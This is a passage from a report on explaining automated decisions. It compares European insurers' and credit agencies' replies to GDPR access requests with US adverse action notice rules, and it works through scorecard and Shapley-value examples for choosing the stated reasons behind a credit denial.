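Some insurers that cited secrecy still listed the main factors and withheld only the formula, which made them more helpful than some other insurers. A company's size, age and ownership made no visible difference, and answers differed only slightly between countries. The variation seems to come mostly from how each company, or perhaps each employee, interpreted the request.

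The best German reply listed all the information used to set the customer's premium and gave figures and percentages for the weight of individual factors, so she could see which changes might lower her price. This weakens the claim that competition makes disclosing this much impossible, though one example doesn't prove that every insurer could do it safely.

Replies about credit checks were at least as vague as those about insurance. Of the 22 organisations that told Wulf and Seizov they used automated credit checks, 12 disclosed nothing about the method and nine referred only to a mathematical-statistical procedure. Only the online optician Mister Spex named the method, logistic regression, and the main inputs, the customer's address and past payment behaviour. The others had some legal grounds for withholding the method at the time, because Germany's Federal Court had ruled in 2014 that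 SCHUFA could keep its scoring method secret. Some companies cited that ruling in their replies.

Across all industries, Wulf and Seizov judged that 18 of the 100 organisations had fully described their automated processing. Another 31 said they made no automated decisions, so about one in four of the rest gave a full description. This standard is demanding because it includes the mathematical nature of the processing, which the 2025 judgment doesn't require. 57 of the replies met the GDPR's own general requirement of clear and intelligible information.

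Regulators had similar impressions. Of the ten authorities that answered Custers and Heijne's question, only three said companies generally describe how their algorithms work, although 11 of 16 considered such a description essential. Article 15 also requires information about consequences, but only one authority in eight had seen companies set out the advantages and disadvantages for the person.

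### Whether the insurers owed an explanation

The insurers have a good defence. On a narrow reading, Article 15 requires an explanation only for decisions covered by Article 22, and a slightly higher home insurance premium may not be significant enough to qualify. If it doesn't, a 45-word reply is lawful, and an insurer that explains how burglary rates affect its prices is doing more than the law requires.

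However, the article can be read more broadly. A company owes the explanation "at least in those cases", which could mean that it also owes one for other automated decisions. The Polish, Finnish and Swedish versions of the article seem to favour this reading more than the English one does, and all the language versions have equal authority. Recital 63 also refers to the logic of "any automatic personal data processing". A Swedish insurer and a Dutch one could therefore have read the same article in good faith and reached different conclusions about whether it applied.

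The defence is weaker for credit scoring, where the SCHUFA judgment later confirmed that a score can itself be a decision. It also doesn't excuse ignoring a request or replying with an irrelevant form. A company that believes it owes no explanation can say so, as one German insurer did when it told its customer it had made no automated decision about her.

She had no way to check that statement. The Uber deactivation case shows how unreliable such statements can be. According to Wulf and Seizov, Uber's privacy statement indicated that deactivating drivers for fraud was fully automated, but the company argued in court that people were involved. The Amsterdam District Court believed Uber in 2021, though the appeal court later largely disagreed.

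### Accuracy and comparability

None of the researchers had access to a company's model, so they couldn't test directly whether an explanation was true, but comparing similar companies gave them an indirect check. Wulf and Seizov's sample included eight airlines and a frequent-flyer programme. British Airways and Delta reported no automated processing, while airBaltic and easyJet mentioned only cookies. Ryanair described an algorithm that assigns seats to keep the aircraft balanced, and Lufthansa described checks for creditworthiness and stolen cards.

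All airlines have to balance aircraft and guard against stolen cards, so the differences between their replies probably reflect reporting more than technology. Cookies allow a firmer check, because anyone can see whether a website uses them. All nine websites used cookies, but only three of the nine replies mentioned them. Some companies may reasonably have thought the question didn't cover cookies. Even so, a customer comparing the replies would have wrongly concluded that some airlines process far less data automatically than others.

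Replies can differ even within a company. Two of the German participants had the same insurer and sent it the same letter. One received only a list of factors, while the other received an outline of the calculation, in which the insurer multiplies a risk rate for the area by the living space, subtracts discounts and adds tax. Four employees signed the two replies. The five-country test had only one customer per insurer, so it could not have detected such a difference.

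Vagueness also prevents outsiders from checking a reply against a company's other statements. *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses* (2025) compares major online services' replies to general access requests in 2018 and 2023. The process worked well for nearly all of the services, but their replies were too vague to match with their privacy policies.

### Few people ask

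*Response to EC stocktaking exercise on application of GDPR* (2019), by the insurers' trade body Insurance Europe, covers 14 national markets during the GDPR's first ten months. Most of these markets reported no requests for an explanation or for human intervention in an automated decision. In one study, none of the 12 German participants had used the right to information before the researchers asked them to.

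In Wulf and Seizov's survey, 13% of respondents didn't know that they could ask companies about their data and 77% had never felt the need. Only 10% had made an access request of any kind. Complaints are rarer still. Only two authorities, in Malta and Spain, told Custers and Heijne that they had received a complaint about explanations of automated decisions, and each had received just one. The Spanish complainant had been unable to get a credit card, and the authority ordered the card company to answer him in full.

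These figures don't show that people are indifferent. More than half of the survey respondents didn't know whether an algorithm had ever made a decision about them, and people are unlikely to ask about a decision they haven't noticed. The German participants also had trouble finding out how to ask. One insurer set out customers' rights only in a long PDF in small type. When asked how much they wanted to know, 79% of respondents chose at least the basic logic of the algorithm, although saying so in a survey takes no effort.

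### Replies since the judgments

Nobody appears to have repeated these tests since the Court of Justice ruled. The recent evidence comes mainly from disputes in Austria. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that on 28 May 2025 the Federal Administrative Court found that a credit agency had given inadequate information about its decision-making logic. The complaint was from December 2018, so the ruling is weak evidence of how companies answer now.

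A newer case concerned the credit agency KSV1870, whose automated rating led an energy supplier to refuse a customer automatically. Two years after the SCHUFA judgment, both companies had failed to explain the refusal. noyb (2025), which represented the customer, reported that Austria's data protection authority had ordered both to explain their decisions, though the order was not final and noyb expected an appeal. datenschutz-notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* adds that the authority accepted the supplier's automated process as necessary for a contract but reprimanded the supplier for providing poor information.

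In the most ambitious use of the right so far, more than 2,400 people requested their data from another credit agency, CRIF, as part of a campaign described in noyb's *Over 40,000 CRIF queries* (2025). CRIF says it answered the requests on 26 August 2025. The replies contained more than 28,000 scores. noyb's first evaluation found that men scored significantly worse than women, and that city dwellers scored worse than people in rural areas.

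By pooling their replies, the participants found a pattern in the scoring that no single letter could have shown. But they were volunteers, and the pattern alone doesn't show whether CRIF's model uses sex and address directly.

### The case for a standard notice

Wulf and Seizov attribute the uneven replies mostly to the lack of a clear standard and less to deliberate concealment. Nearly a third of the organisations had copied their privacy policy or referred to it. Wulf and Seizov propose a standard one-page notice stating the purposes of the processing, its basic logic and the data it uses, with examples of the groups into which the algorithm sorts customers. Companies would update the page whenever they changed their practices. A separate technical document, including source code, would serve regulators, consumer organisations and other expert readers.

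They calculated that the one-page notice would satisfy 85% of the consumers they surveyed, everyone except those who wanted to see the code. That figure comes from a question about how much detail people wanted. They didn't test whether anyone could understand or use such a page.

A standard notice would probably do the most to make companies' answers comparable. If every airline had to state under the same heading whether it profiles customers, an implausible "no" would stand out beside other airlines' answers. But the proposed page describes the system in general, and people are now also entitled to an explanation of their own result. A better form would add the customer's own data and the changes that would have led to a different outcome, though someone would still have to check that the answers were true.

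A form also wouldn't help if the company decided that it had no automated decision to explain. Custers and Heijne suggest a "comply-or-explain" approach, in which a company that withholds information has to identify what it is withholding and give detailed reasons. A customer who was refused information would then at least have specific reasons to challenge.

Companies are unlikely to adopt short standard notices on their own. Wulf and Seizov cite evidence that German businesses hesitate to use one-page formats in consumer contracts because a court might reject them. An official template would remove much of that risk.

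## Notices of credit denial in the United States

Since March 1977, American lenders have had to tell refused applicants why they were refused, or how to find out. The European companies asked for an explanation could often reply that they had made no decision that required one. American lenders have much less room to do that, because federal law lists the events that trigger a notice, sets a deadline and requires specific reasons. But lenders may choose how they work out which reasons counted most, and that choice can change the reasons an applicant is given.

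### Two laws and two sets of reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 originally banned lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress extended the ban to race, colour, religion, national origin and age, and added the duty to give reasons. *Scope of prohibition*, the section of the U.S. Code that contains both, requires a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If the decision is an "adverse action", the applicant is entitled to the specific reasons for it. Adverse actions include denying or revoking credit, changing the terms of existing credit, and refusing to grant credit in roughly the amount or on roughly the terms requested.

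The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, drew on court decisions and a Senate report to identify several purposes of the duty in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). Lenders who know they must explain their decisions have less freedom to discriminate. Applicants who learn the reasons can improve their credit or correct a mistake. Congress also expected the notices to increase competition between lenders.

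Regulation B turns the Act into detailed requirements. The lender's statement must give the "principal reasons", and cannot just say that the applicant failed to meet the lender's internal standards or reach a qualifying score. An official interpretation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds detail, including rules on choosing reasons from a credit score.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act, passed in 1970, requires a separate notice for decisions based on a consumer report, such as a credit bureau's file. This duty also covers employers, landlords and insurers. According to the U.S. Code, the notice must include any credit score used and the name and contact details of the agency that supplied the report. It must also state the recipient's right to get a free copy of the report within 60 days and to dispute errors in it. Alongside the score, the lender lists up to four key factors that lowered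 it, or five if one is the number of recent inquiries about the person's credit.

These key factors explain the score, whereas the principal reasons explain the lender's decision. Suppose a lender refuses someone because her income is too low for the loan, and her score lost points for late payments and a short credit history. Listing only those two factors would not satisfy the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, because the lender must also give her income as the reason. The lender can't refer her to the credit bureau for the reasons either, and the notice must state that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot give the specific reasons for it. In Europe, by contrast, the SCHUFA ruling settled that a scoring agency could owe an explanation too.

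A lender must give a refused applicant its principal reasons in either case, but how easily she can correct a false record depends on where the lender got it. If the lender refuses her over missed rent it found in a consumer report, she can get the report and dispute it. If the lender got the record directly from her landlord, it has to disclose only "the nature of the information", and only if she asks in writing within 60 days. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) points out this difference and reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending practices.

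### What lenders must do and what they may choose

The table sorts the requirements for consumer credit by the five parts of a disclosure rule.

| Part | Fixed | Open |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Refusals, revocations and worse terms, with a 30-day deadline | Whether to send the reasons at once or only on request |
| Content | Specific, accurate principal reasons | The number of reasons, and how or why each one counted |
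| Form | A written notice with prescribed legal information | Whether to use an official sample form |
| Method | Nothing beyond a loose test of similar results | How to select the principal reasons from a score |
| Checking | Regulators and courts can act after the event | Whether anyone tests the reasons before the notice goes out |

A lender must give an applicant reasons whether the refusal came from a loan officer or a scoring system, so it can't avoid this duty by adding a person to the end of an automated process. The CFPB also specifies how to explain decisions that combine the two. If an applicant fails the scoring stage, the reasons must come from the score. If she passes it and an officer then refuses her, they must come from the officer's review, even if the score also reflected the same facts. If her score falls in a grey band between passing and failing and an officer then refuses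 her, the reasons must come from both.

The fixed parts have some gaps. Instead of giving reasons, a lender may send a notice telling the applicant that she can request them within 60 days, and it then has 30 days to answer. An applicant who took the full 60 days to ask could lawfully wait four months from applying to learn the reasons. A lender that handled no more than 150 applications in the previous year may give its notices orally. According to Nolo's *Do Lenders Have to Tell You Why You Are Denied Credit?*, a lender that offers different terms instead of refusing outright may have up to 90 days to send a notice if the applicant doesn't accept the offer.

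The regulation does not set a number of reasons, though many people in the industry speak of a four-reason limit. The official interpretation advises only that more than four reasons are "not likely to be helpful". It also lets lenders name a factor without describing how or why it hurt the applicant, so a notice may say "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Most readers will guess that the residence was too short, but they may not know whether "number of accounts" means too many or too few.

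### A scorecard with three possible first reasons

When a lender relies on a credit score, the official interpretation allows "various methods" for selecting the principal reasons and describes two. Both select the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below average, using the average either for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark or for all applicants. A lender may use any other method that produces results "substantially similar" to those of either one.

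If the applicant has *s* points on a factor and the benchmark is *b*, her shortfall is *b* − *s*. The lender calculates the shortfall for every factor and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls.

A hypothetical scorecard has four factors and a pass mark of 180. An applicant scores 60 points for payment history, 40 for card use (the share of her card limits she has borrowed), 20 for length of credit history and 15 for recent inquiries. Her total is 135, so the lender refuses her. The table shows her shortfalls against the two official benchmarks and against a third that a lender might consider, the maximum points available.

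| Factor | Her points | Average just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 70 (10 short) | 88 (28 short) | 100 (40 short) |
| Card use | 40 | 58 (18 short) | 55 (15 short) | 75 (35 short) |
| Length of history | 20 | 35 (15 short) | 40 (20 short) | 70 (50 short) |
| Inquiries | 15 | 20 (5 short) | 22 (7 short) | 30 (15 short) |

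The applicant's main problem depends on the comparison, even though the scorecard, her application and the decision stay the same. It is card use when she is compared with people who narrowly passed, payment history when she is compared with all applicants, and length of credit history when she is compared with the maximum. She might respond to these reasons by paying down her cards, making sure she never misses a payment, or waiting several years.

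The average just above the pass mark shows how she differs from people the lender only just accepted, which is probably closest to what a refused applicant wants to know. The average of all applicants shows where she is unusually weak, but it includes people who passed easily. Her shortfall from the maximum reflects the scorecard's design more than her own record. An applicant with average points on every factor would fall short of the maxima by 12, 20, 30 and 8, so length of history would come first for that person too. A lender using this benchmark could give many people the same first reason simply because the scorecard offers many points for a long history and few applicants earn them.

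It isn't clear whether using the maximum would be lawful here. The official interpretation doesn't list it, so a lender would have to show that its results are substantially similar to those of a listed method. If the lender gives one reason, the results aren't similar, because the maximum puts length of history first and neither official benchmark does. If it gives two, the maximum produces the same pair as the average of all applicants, length of history and payment history, but in the opposite order. The interpretation doesn't specify whether order matters, or for what share of applicants the results have to match. The two official methods also differ from each other in this example.

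Even a lender that keeps to one benchmark can change which reason comes first by updating its data, since the averages may come from either the development or the later use of the scoring system. Suppose the lender starts advertising to riskier customers and the average payment history score of all applicants falls from 88 to 79. The applicant's shortfall on payment history drops to 19, so length of history, with a shortfall of 20, becomes the first reason.

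This scorecard has only four factors, so a lender that gave four reasons would send every refused applicant the same list. Four reasons are informative only when the scorecard has many more than four factors.

She needed 45 more points, and she could not learn from any of the three benchmarks what would have been enough. If she matched the narrowly accepted group on card use, payment history and length of history, she would still have only 178 points. Only length of history could have got her past the pass mark by itself, because it could add 50 points, while a perfect payment history would add 40. A counterfactual explanation would have to name a change that would have got her the loan, but an American notice can truthfully list card use first even though no improvement in card use alone would have been enough.

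The rule still allows much better checks than the European one did. An examiner with the scorecard can see whether it included the stated factors, recalculate the shortfalls and check whether the lender followed its own method. But two lenders with identical scorecards could give the same applicant different first reasons and both comply. This flexibility seems to gain very little for a conventional scorecard. Lenders make these decisions in large numbers with similar tools, and on Kaplow's account, it is better to settle details in advance under those conditions. A regulator could require all lenders to measure shortfalls against the average for applicants just above the pass mark.

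### How a checklist produces vague reasons

Regulation B comes with ten sample forms. Four of them are for notifying people of adverse action, according to *Appendix C to Part 1002*, CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation's appendix. The forms have a checklist of reasons that lenders commonly consider and a blank space for any other reason. Lenders may use the forms, change them or write their own.

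A checklist is a sensible way to handle a high volume of denials, and it keeps lenders from inventing evasive phrases for ordinary reasons. It works less well when a model uses factors that aren't on the list. A lender that produces its letters automatically has to match each factor to a phrase in advance. If its model has 60 inputs and its checklist has 20 phrases, each phrase must cover three inputs on average, and applicants refused for different reasons receive identical letters. Some inputs will fit none of the phrases well. For those, the lender can write a new phrase, which may need legal review, or use the closest one on the regulator's published form.

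Choosing the nearest reason on the form's checklist is unlawful if it doesn't describe the factor the lender used. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB said that lenders using AI could not rely on the checklist when its reasons were not accurate or specific. Lenders had to change the form, or tick "other" and write the real reason.

The circular gives examples of inadequate reasons for denial. A lender that considers only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references" rather than the sample form's broader "insufficient credit references". In a more serious example, an algorithm refuses an applicant because of her profession. The lender might describe this as "insufficient projected income", reasoning that some professions earn less, but the CFPB thought that would probably break the law. The phrase could lead her to send in payslips or ask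 for a raise, neither of which would change the factor that counted against her.

A vague phrase can also hide a factor that the lender shouldn't be using. If a model penalises a profession in which most workers are women, a notice that cites "insufficient projected income" rather than "profession" gives an applicant or her lawyer very little to investigate. This defeats the notice's purpose of discouraging discrimination.

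In another of the circular's examples, a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops. Giving "purchasing history" as the reason would probably be too vague, and the lender would likely have to identify details such as the type of shop or the goods she bought. The circular also cites a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, alleged that the card company CompuCredit had limited people's credit partly because they used their cards at places such as pawn shops and night clubs.

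European insurers, by contrast, had no form to follow and gave uneven answers. A standard notice like the one Wulf and Seizov propose could reproduce the American problem if it included a list of ready-made reasons. A blank space for writing in a reason doesn't solve the problem if filling it in takes more work than ticking a box. The regulator could help by updating the list regularly and requiring lenders to record which model input each phrase stands for.

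### The CFPB's changing guidance on AI

The CFPB first addressed machine learning and credit notices at length in a 2020 blog post, *Innovation spotlight*. The agency hoped that AI would help lenders assess some of the 26 million American adults who had no credit record and the 19 million with too little information for a widely used scoring model. It worried that legal uncertainty was slowing lenders down, and assured them that the existing rules had "built-in flexibility". For example, lenders didn't have to explain how a factor had affected a decision or use any particular list of reasons.

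The two official methods for choosing reasons dated from 1982, and the CFPB acknowledged in the post that lenders might be unsure how to apply them to modern models. It wanted to learn more about this, how accurate explanation tools were for complex models, and how to describe unfamiliar data in words that consumers would understand. It offered legal protection to companies that agreed to test new kinds of disclosure under its supervision.

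Under new leadership, the CFPB took a harder line in May 2022. Circular 2022-03 concluded that the law gave no exemption to lenders whose algorithms were too complex for them to identify the reasons for a refusal, and that a lender's failure to understand its own model was no defence. If a lender can't give specific and accurate reasons, it may not use the model for that decision. The CFPB later added a warning to the 2020 post that its description of the law was incomplete.

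The most demanding passage in the 2022 circular may have been a footnote on post-hoc explanations, which some lenders use and which a separate technique computes after the model has produced its output. The CFPB said that these explanations only approximate the model and that lenders must be able to validate them, which "may not be possible with less interpretable models". It didn't say how close the approximation had to be or how a lender should test it.

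The change was mostly in emphasis, since the post and the circular rely on the same official interpretation. That text requires a lender to disclose a real reason such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. In 2020 the CFPB presented this as flexibility, because a lender could use a factor with no intuitive connection to credit as long as it named the factor. In 2022 it quoted the same passage to show that lenders must name such factors. Both readings are right, but they would have led a lender to different conclusions about how much to spend on its notices.

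### What binds lenders in late 2026

On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 documents, including both circulars, which appear on its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. The National Consumer Law Center, which supports lawyers who represent consumers, found no criticism of any individual document in the CFPB's notice (NCLC 2025). The CFPB objected to informal guidance in general and now wanted to issue it only when it reduced the burden on companies. It was also cutting back enforcement. It said the withdrawal would allow it to review the documents, and it left open the possibility of reissuing some.

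The circulars were never binding. The 2023 circular describes itself as a general statement of policy that creates no legal requirements for outsiders. The duties they described come from the Act, Regulation B and the official interpretation, all of which the withdrawal left in place. Lenders must still give specific principal reasons that accurately describe the factors they considered, and they may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. Regulation B's appendix still contains the sentence on which the 2023 circular mainly relied, which rules out "simply checking the closest identifiable factor".

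The withdrawal removed the worked examples about professions and shopping, the plain statement that complexity is no defence, and the footnote about validating explanations. A lender can now argue slightly more easily that "insufficient income" is a fair description of a penalty for someone's profession, though the text of the regulation makes that a weak argument. The statement about complexity was hardly necessary, because nothing in the Act exempts complicated models. Losing the footnote matters more, because the duty to be accurate implies some form of validation but no binding text requires it directly. NCLC argues that courts can still adopt the circulars' reasoning if they find it persuasive.

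*CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), a July 2026 trade column, reported that the CFPB had issued a "Circular 2026-03" in May with much the same content as its 2022 circular. No CFPB publication or other report appears to confirm this, so lenders and applicants shouldn't rely on it.

Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three amendments, none of which concerns notices, but one may make notices less useful. The CFPB removed the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking practice that harmed a protected group much more than others. An applicant who learns from a notice that a lender penalises her profession may therefore find it harder to base a discrimination claim under the Act on that fact, unless she can show that the lender treated her differently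 because of her sex or race.

Two days later the CFPB revised the procedures that its examiners use to review lenders for discrimination. The procedures no longer refer to disparate impact, the usual name for the effects test, but Financial Services Perspectives (2026) reports that they still include a module on the risks of lenders' models. State attorneys general, banking regulators and the Federal Trade Commission share enforcement with the CFPB, and applicants can sue.

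Some states are adding their own duties. Under a Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, banks must show customers all the data that an AI system used to deny them a loan or a new account, and give them a way to correct errors (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). These requirements would fill a gap in the federal notice, which can list "payment history" as a reason without showing the late payment behind it. But a full list of data could be very long and wouldn't show which items mattered, so the two disclosures should work better together than either would alone.

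### Whether the notices work

The duty is nearly fifty years old, but there is little public evidence about its results. The notices go to individuals, so outsiders can't collect them, and regulators generally keep what they find in bank examinations confidential. Most known failures are known from enforcement cases, which document problems at particular lenders but not how common those problems are elsewhere.

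In November 2023 the CFPB ordered Citibank to pay $25.9 million after finding that employees, rather than an algorithm, had singled out credit card applicants whose surnames suggested Armenian descent and had given those they refused false reasons. The notices met the deadline and contained specific reasons, so recipients had no cause to doubt them. An investigator needed access to the bank's records to discover that the reasons were false. A rule about choosing benchmarks, however careful, would not have helped these applicants.

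The CompuCredit complaint is weaker evidence than its place in the 2023 circular might suggest. It shows that regulators believed the lender was using shopping data to limit credit, but not what CompuCredit wrote in its notices or whether any customer learned about the practice from one.

There is better evidence that some people have errors to correct. In a study that the Federal Trade Commission sent to Congress in December 2012, 1,001 consumers reviewed their credit reports with expert help. About one in four identified an error that might affect their credit score, and about one in twenty saw their score rise enough after a dispute that they might have been offered better terms. A notice that leads people to check their reports could therefore help a minority of them a great deal. But the participants were volunteers and had help, so the study doesn't show how many people who receive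 a refusal letter order the free report, read it correctly and dispute the errors they find.

That question is hard to answer with ordinary credit data. If refused applicants later have better scores, the notice may have helped them, but they may also have paid off debts because the refusal alarmed them, or recovered from a bad year. The CFPB's public database of consumer complaints contains useful individual stories, but people who complain are unlikely to be typical of those who receive notices. Congress also hoped that notices would discourage discrimination, but if a lender dropped a suspect factor because it would have looked bad in a notice, the notices it sent would contain no evidence of that decision.

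Research on whether applicants understand the notices is just as scarce. Using the scorecard example, researchers could give refused applicants "card use", "you have borrowed too much of your card limits", or the second phrase with the actual percentage and the level that would have earned more points, and then ask what they would do next. A lender could run the same comparison with real notices, assigning the wording at random and counting how many people dispute an error, pay down a balance or apply again successfully. The law already allows the clearer versions, since the official interpretation neither requires lenders to explain how a factor counted nor forbids them from doing so.

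## Computing the reasons for a machine-learning credit decision

A lender using a scorecard can see how many points an applicant lost on each factor. A machine-learning model provides no such breakdown. It may use hundreds of inputs, and the effect of one can depend on the values of others. Heavy card use, for example, might count strongly against someone with late payments but hardly at all against anyone else. The lender must still give a refused applicant the principal reasons for the decision, and American law doesn't prescribe a technique for finding them.

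FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026) describes how banks work out the reasons for refusing an applicant. FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, based the framework on discussions among banks, mostly about models they build themselves. A bank chooses a technique for measuring how much each input mattered, picks a group to compare the applicant with, sorts the inputs into reasons, words the reasons and tests the result. Because the banks were describing their own practices, the framework is better evidence of what careful lenders aim for than of what applicants receive.

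### Choosing a technique

Some lenders constrain the model so that they can interpret it directly, for example by making predicted risk move in only one direction as an input rises. Others use a more complex model and explain its decisions with a post-hoc technique.

In an early approach, lenders trained a linear "proxy" model to predict the complex model's outputs, then explained the proxy by familiar methods. But a simple linear model gives each input a fixed weight, so it can't show that card use matters more for people who pay late. It can also closely match the complex model's outputs while weighting the inputs quite differently. FinRegLab reports wide agreement that proxy models don't produce accurate enough explanations, and advises lenders not to use them for notices.

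LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations, applies the same idea to one applicant at a time. It samples data points, gives more weight to those that resemble the applicant, and fits a simple model to the complex model's predictions for the sampled points. The user must define resemblance, and the explanation can change considerably with that definition or with the number of points. Lenders use LIME less than they once did, sometimes only as a baseline for judging other tools.

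Many lenders have moved to Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) works out a version for credit notices at the bank Wells Fargo. SHAP, a popular free software package, estimates the values for many kinds of model. For neural networks, lenders tend to use a related technique, integrated gradients, which adds up the model's responses along a straight path from a reference applicant to the refused one.

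### How Shapley values divide a prediction

The calculation starts from a reference group, the people with whom the lender compares the applicant. The lender replaces their data with hers, one input at a time, and records how much each replacement changes the predicted risk. The change can depend on which inputs the lender has already replaced, so the Shapley value of an input is its average change over all possible orders:

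φ*ⱼ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (|*F*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*F*|! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

*F* is the set of all inputs, and the sum covers every set *S* of inputs that leaves out input *j*. The term *v*(*S*) is the predicted risk when the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values and the others have the reference group's values. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in *S* come before *j*, as *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) explains.

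Suppose a model has two inputs, card use and late payments. The predicted risk of default is 0.10 for the reference group, 0.14 with only the applicant's card use, 0.20 with only her late payments, and 0.40 with both.

| Order of replacement | Added by card use | Added by late payments |
|---|---|---|
| Card use, then late payments | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| Late payments, then card use | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.12 | 0.18 |

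Late payments would be her first reason. The two values add up to 0.30, the whole difference between her predicted risk and the group's. Card use alone adds 0.04 and late payments alone add 0.10. The remaining 0.16 appears only when she has both problems, and the Shapley method splits it equally between them.

Two inputs require four predictions, and each additional input doubles the number. A model with 20 inputs would need more than a million, so software has to estimate the values by sampling or by using the structure of a particular type of model. FinRegLab warns that too few samples produce noisy values. Replacing inputs separately can also produce impossible combinations, such as the applicant's card balance with another person's credit limit and percentage of the limit in use.

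### Choosing the reference group

The lender has to choose whom to compare the applicant with, because the formula doesn't determine this. Suppose the lender switches to a safer reference group, with a predicted risk of 0.05. Her card use alone now raises the figure to 0.17, and her late payments alone raise it to 0.11. Her own prediction is still 0.40. Card use adds 0.12 or 0.29, depending on which factor is counted first, and late payments add 0.06 or 0.23. The averages are 0.205 for card use and 0.145 for late payments, so card use now ranks above late payments, reversing the earlier order. This could happen if people in the safer group borrow very little on their cards but sometimes pay late.

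By default, many SHAP tools compare the applicant with a random sample from the data used to develop the model. According to FinRegLab, many lenders instead use approved applicants, because a notice has to explain a refusal, while others use everyone who applied. Some lenders measure how far an applicant fell below the maximum score, so they don't have to adjust the method whenever they change the pass mark. As the scorecard example showed, that benchmark can produce a different first reason from both official benchmarks.

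Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue for comparing applicants with a reference close to the pass mark, as one of the two official scorecard methods does, so that the notice shows them where they fell short of qualifying. Nair and colleagues' method allows such a reference, but their example uses a profile well inside the approved range.

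The leading reason given for a refusal can still depend on which barely approved applicants are used for comparison. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) generated artificial credit files, trained a model on them, and set the pass mark so that it refused the riskiest 20%. They explained 400 refusals in each of five runs by comparing the refused applicants with people who had only just passed. When they replaced a random 50 of these people with the 50 whom the model treated as most similar to the applicant, the leading reason changed for 32% of applicants. The model's errors mattered less, since replacing the trained model with the true risk formula behind the artificial data changed the leading reason for only about 7%.

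One of the artificial applicants used 53% of her card limits and had recently fallen seriously behind on an account. When she was compared with the random group, which also used 53% on average, card use contributed almost nothing to her refusal and late payments ranked first as a reason. Everyone in the more similar group had also paid late, but they used only 27% of their limits, so card use ranked first when she was compared with them. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the change was unusually large. Since both groups consist of people who narrowly passed, the official interpretation does little to help a lender choose between them.

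### Grouping the inputs and wording the reasons

A model with hundreds of inputs usually has many that measure nearly the same thing. In an example from FinRegLab, the four inputs that weighed most against an applicant are all counts of late card payments, for different cards and periods. Their Shapley values are 0.2, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.15, and four other inputs have values of 0.1 each. If the lender listed the top four inputs, the applicant would receive four versions of one reason and would not learn about her other problems.

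Adding up the values within each group gives a more useful list:

| Reason | Total Shapley value |
|---|---|
| Too many recent late payments on card accounts | 0.7 |
| Credit utilisation too high | 0.2 |
| Unsecured balances too high | 0.1 |
| Recent bankruptcies | 0.1 |

Grouping can also hide an unusual input, as a vague checklist phrase does. A category with many inputs can reach the top of the list just because many small contributions add up. FinRegLab advises lenders not to group inputs merely because they are correlated.

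FinRegLab considers it valid to add up Shapley values within a group of inputs, but Sudjianto and Burakov point out that the total generally differs from the value the group would get if the lender treated it as a single input from the start. Suppose a model adds 0.12 to the predicted risk only when card use, recent late payments and older late payments are all bad. As three separate inputs, they get 0.04 each, so late payments total 0.08. If the lender combines the two late-payment inputs before calculating, late payments and card use get 0.06 each. A different factor worth 0.05 would rank above card use under the first procedure and below it under the second.

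The wording of a reason can also make it inaccurate. Models often treat both very low and very high credit use as signs of risk, so a standard phrase such as "credit usage too high" would be false for an applicant who scored worse because they barely used credit. The lender can constrain the model so that predicted risk only rises with use, but the model may then predict less well. The lender can also split the input in two, or name the factor without saying whether it was too high or too low.

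Some lenders have asked the CFPB to extend its short list of sample reasons, according to FinRegLab, while others fear that standard wording would discourage them from using new kinds of data. Few lenders appear to test their wording on customers.

### The FinRegLab and Stanford tests

For *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), Blattner and Spiess, both then at Stanford's business school, worked with FinRegLab to test explanation tools on real credit data. The report says the team knew of no other public, independent evaluation of its kind. The study's funders included JPMorgan Chase and Mastercard's Center for Inclusive Growth.

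The team used credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017 to build four models. Two fairly simple models were a logistic regression (the traditional statistical method for credit scoring) and a small neural network. The other two, a set of decision trees and a large neural network, used hundreds of inputs. The team then selected 3,000 people whose chance of default was above 10% according to the decision-tree model, and treated them as refused. Five companies supplied tools, and the researchers added four open-source versions. For each person and model, a tool had to identify the four inputs that drove the refusal.

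Nobody knows the true reasons behind a complex model's prediction, so the researchers tested the answers indirectly. In the neighbour test, they looked for another applicant who closely matched the refused applicant on the four named inputs. If those inputs drove the refusal, the model should refuse the match too. In the perturbation test, they improved the four inputs and measured how far the predicted risk fell. For comparison, they repeated both tests with four random inputs, and the perturbation test also with the four inputs most closely correlated with the named ones.

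The table gives average results. A good tool has few accepted matches and many reversed refusals.

| How the tool chose inputs | Complex models: matches accepted | Complex models: refusals reversed | Logistic regression: matches accepted | Logistic regression: refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
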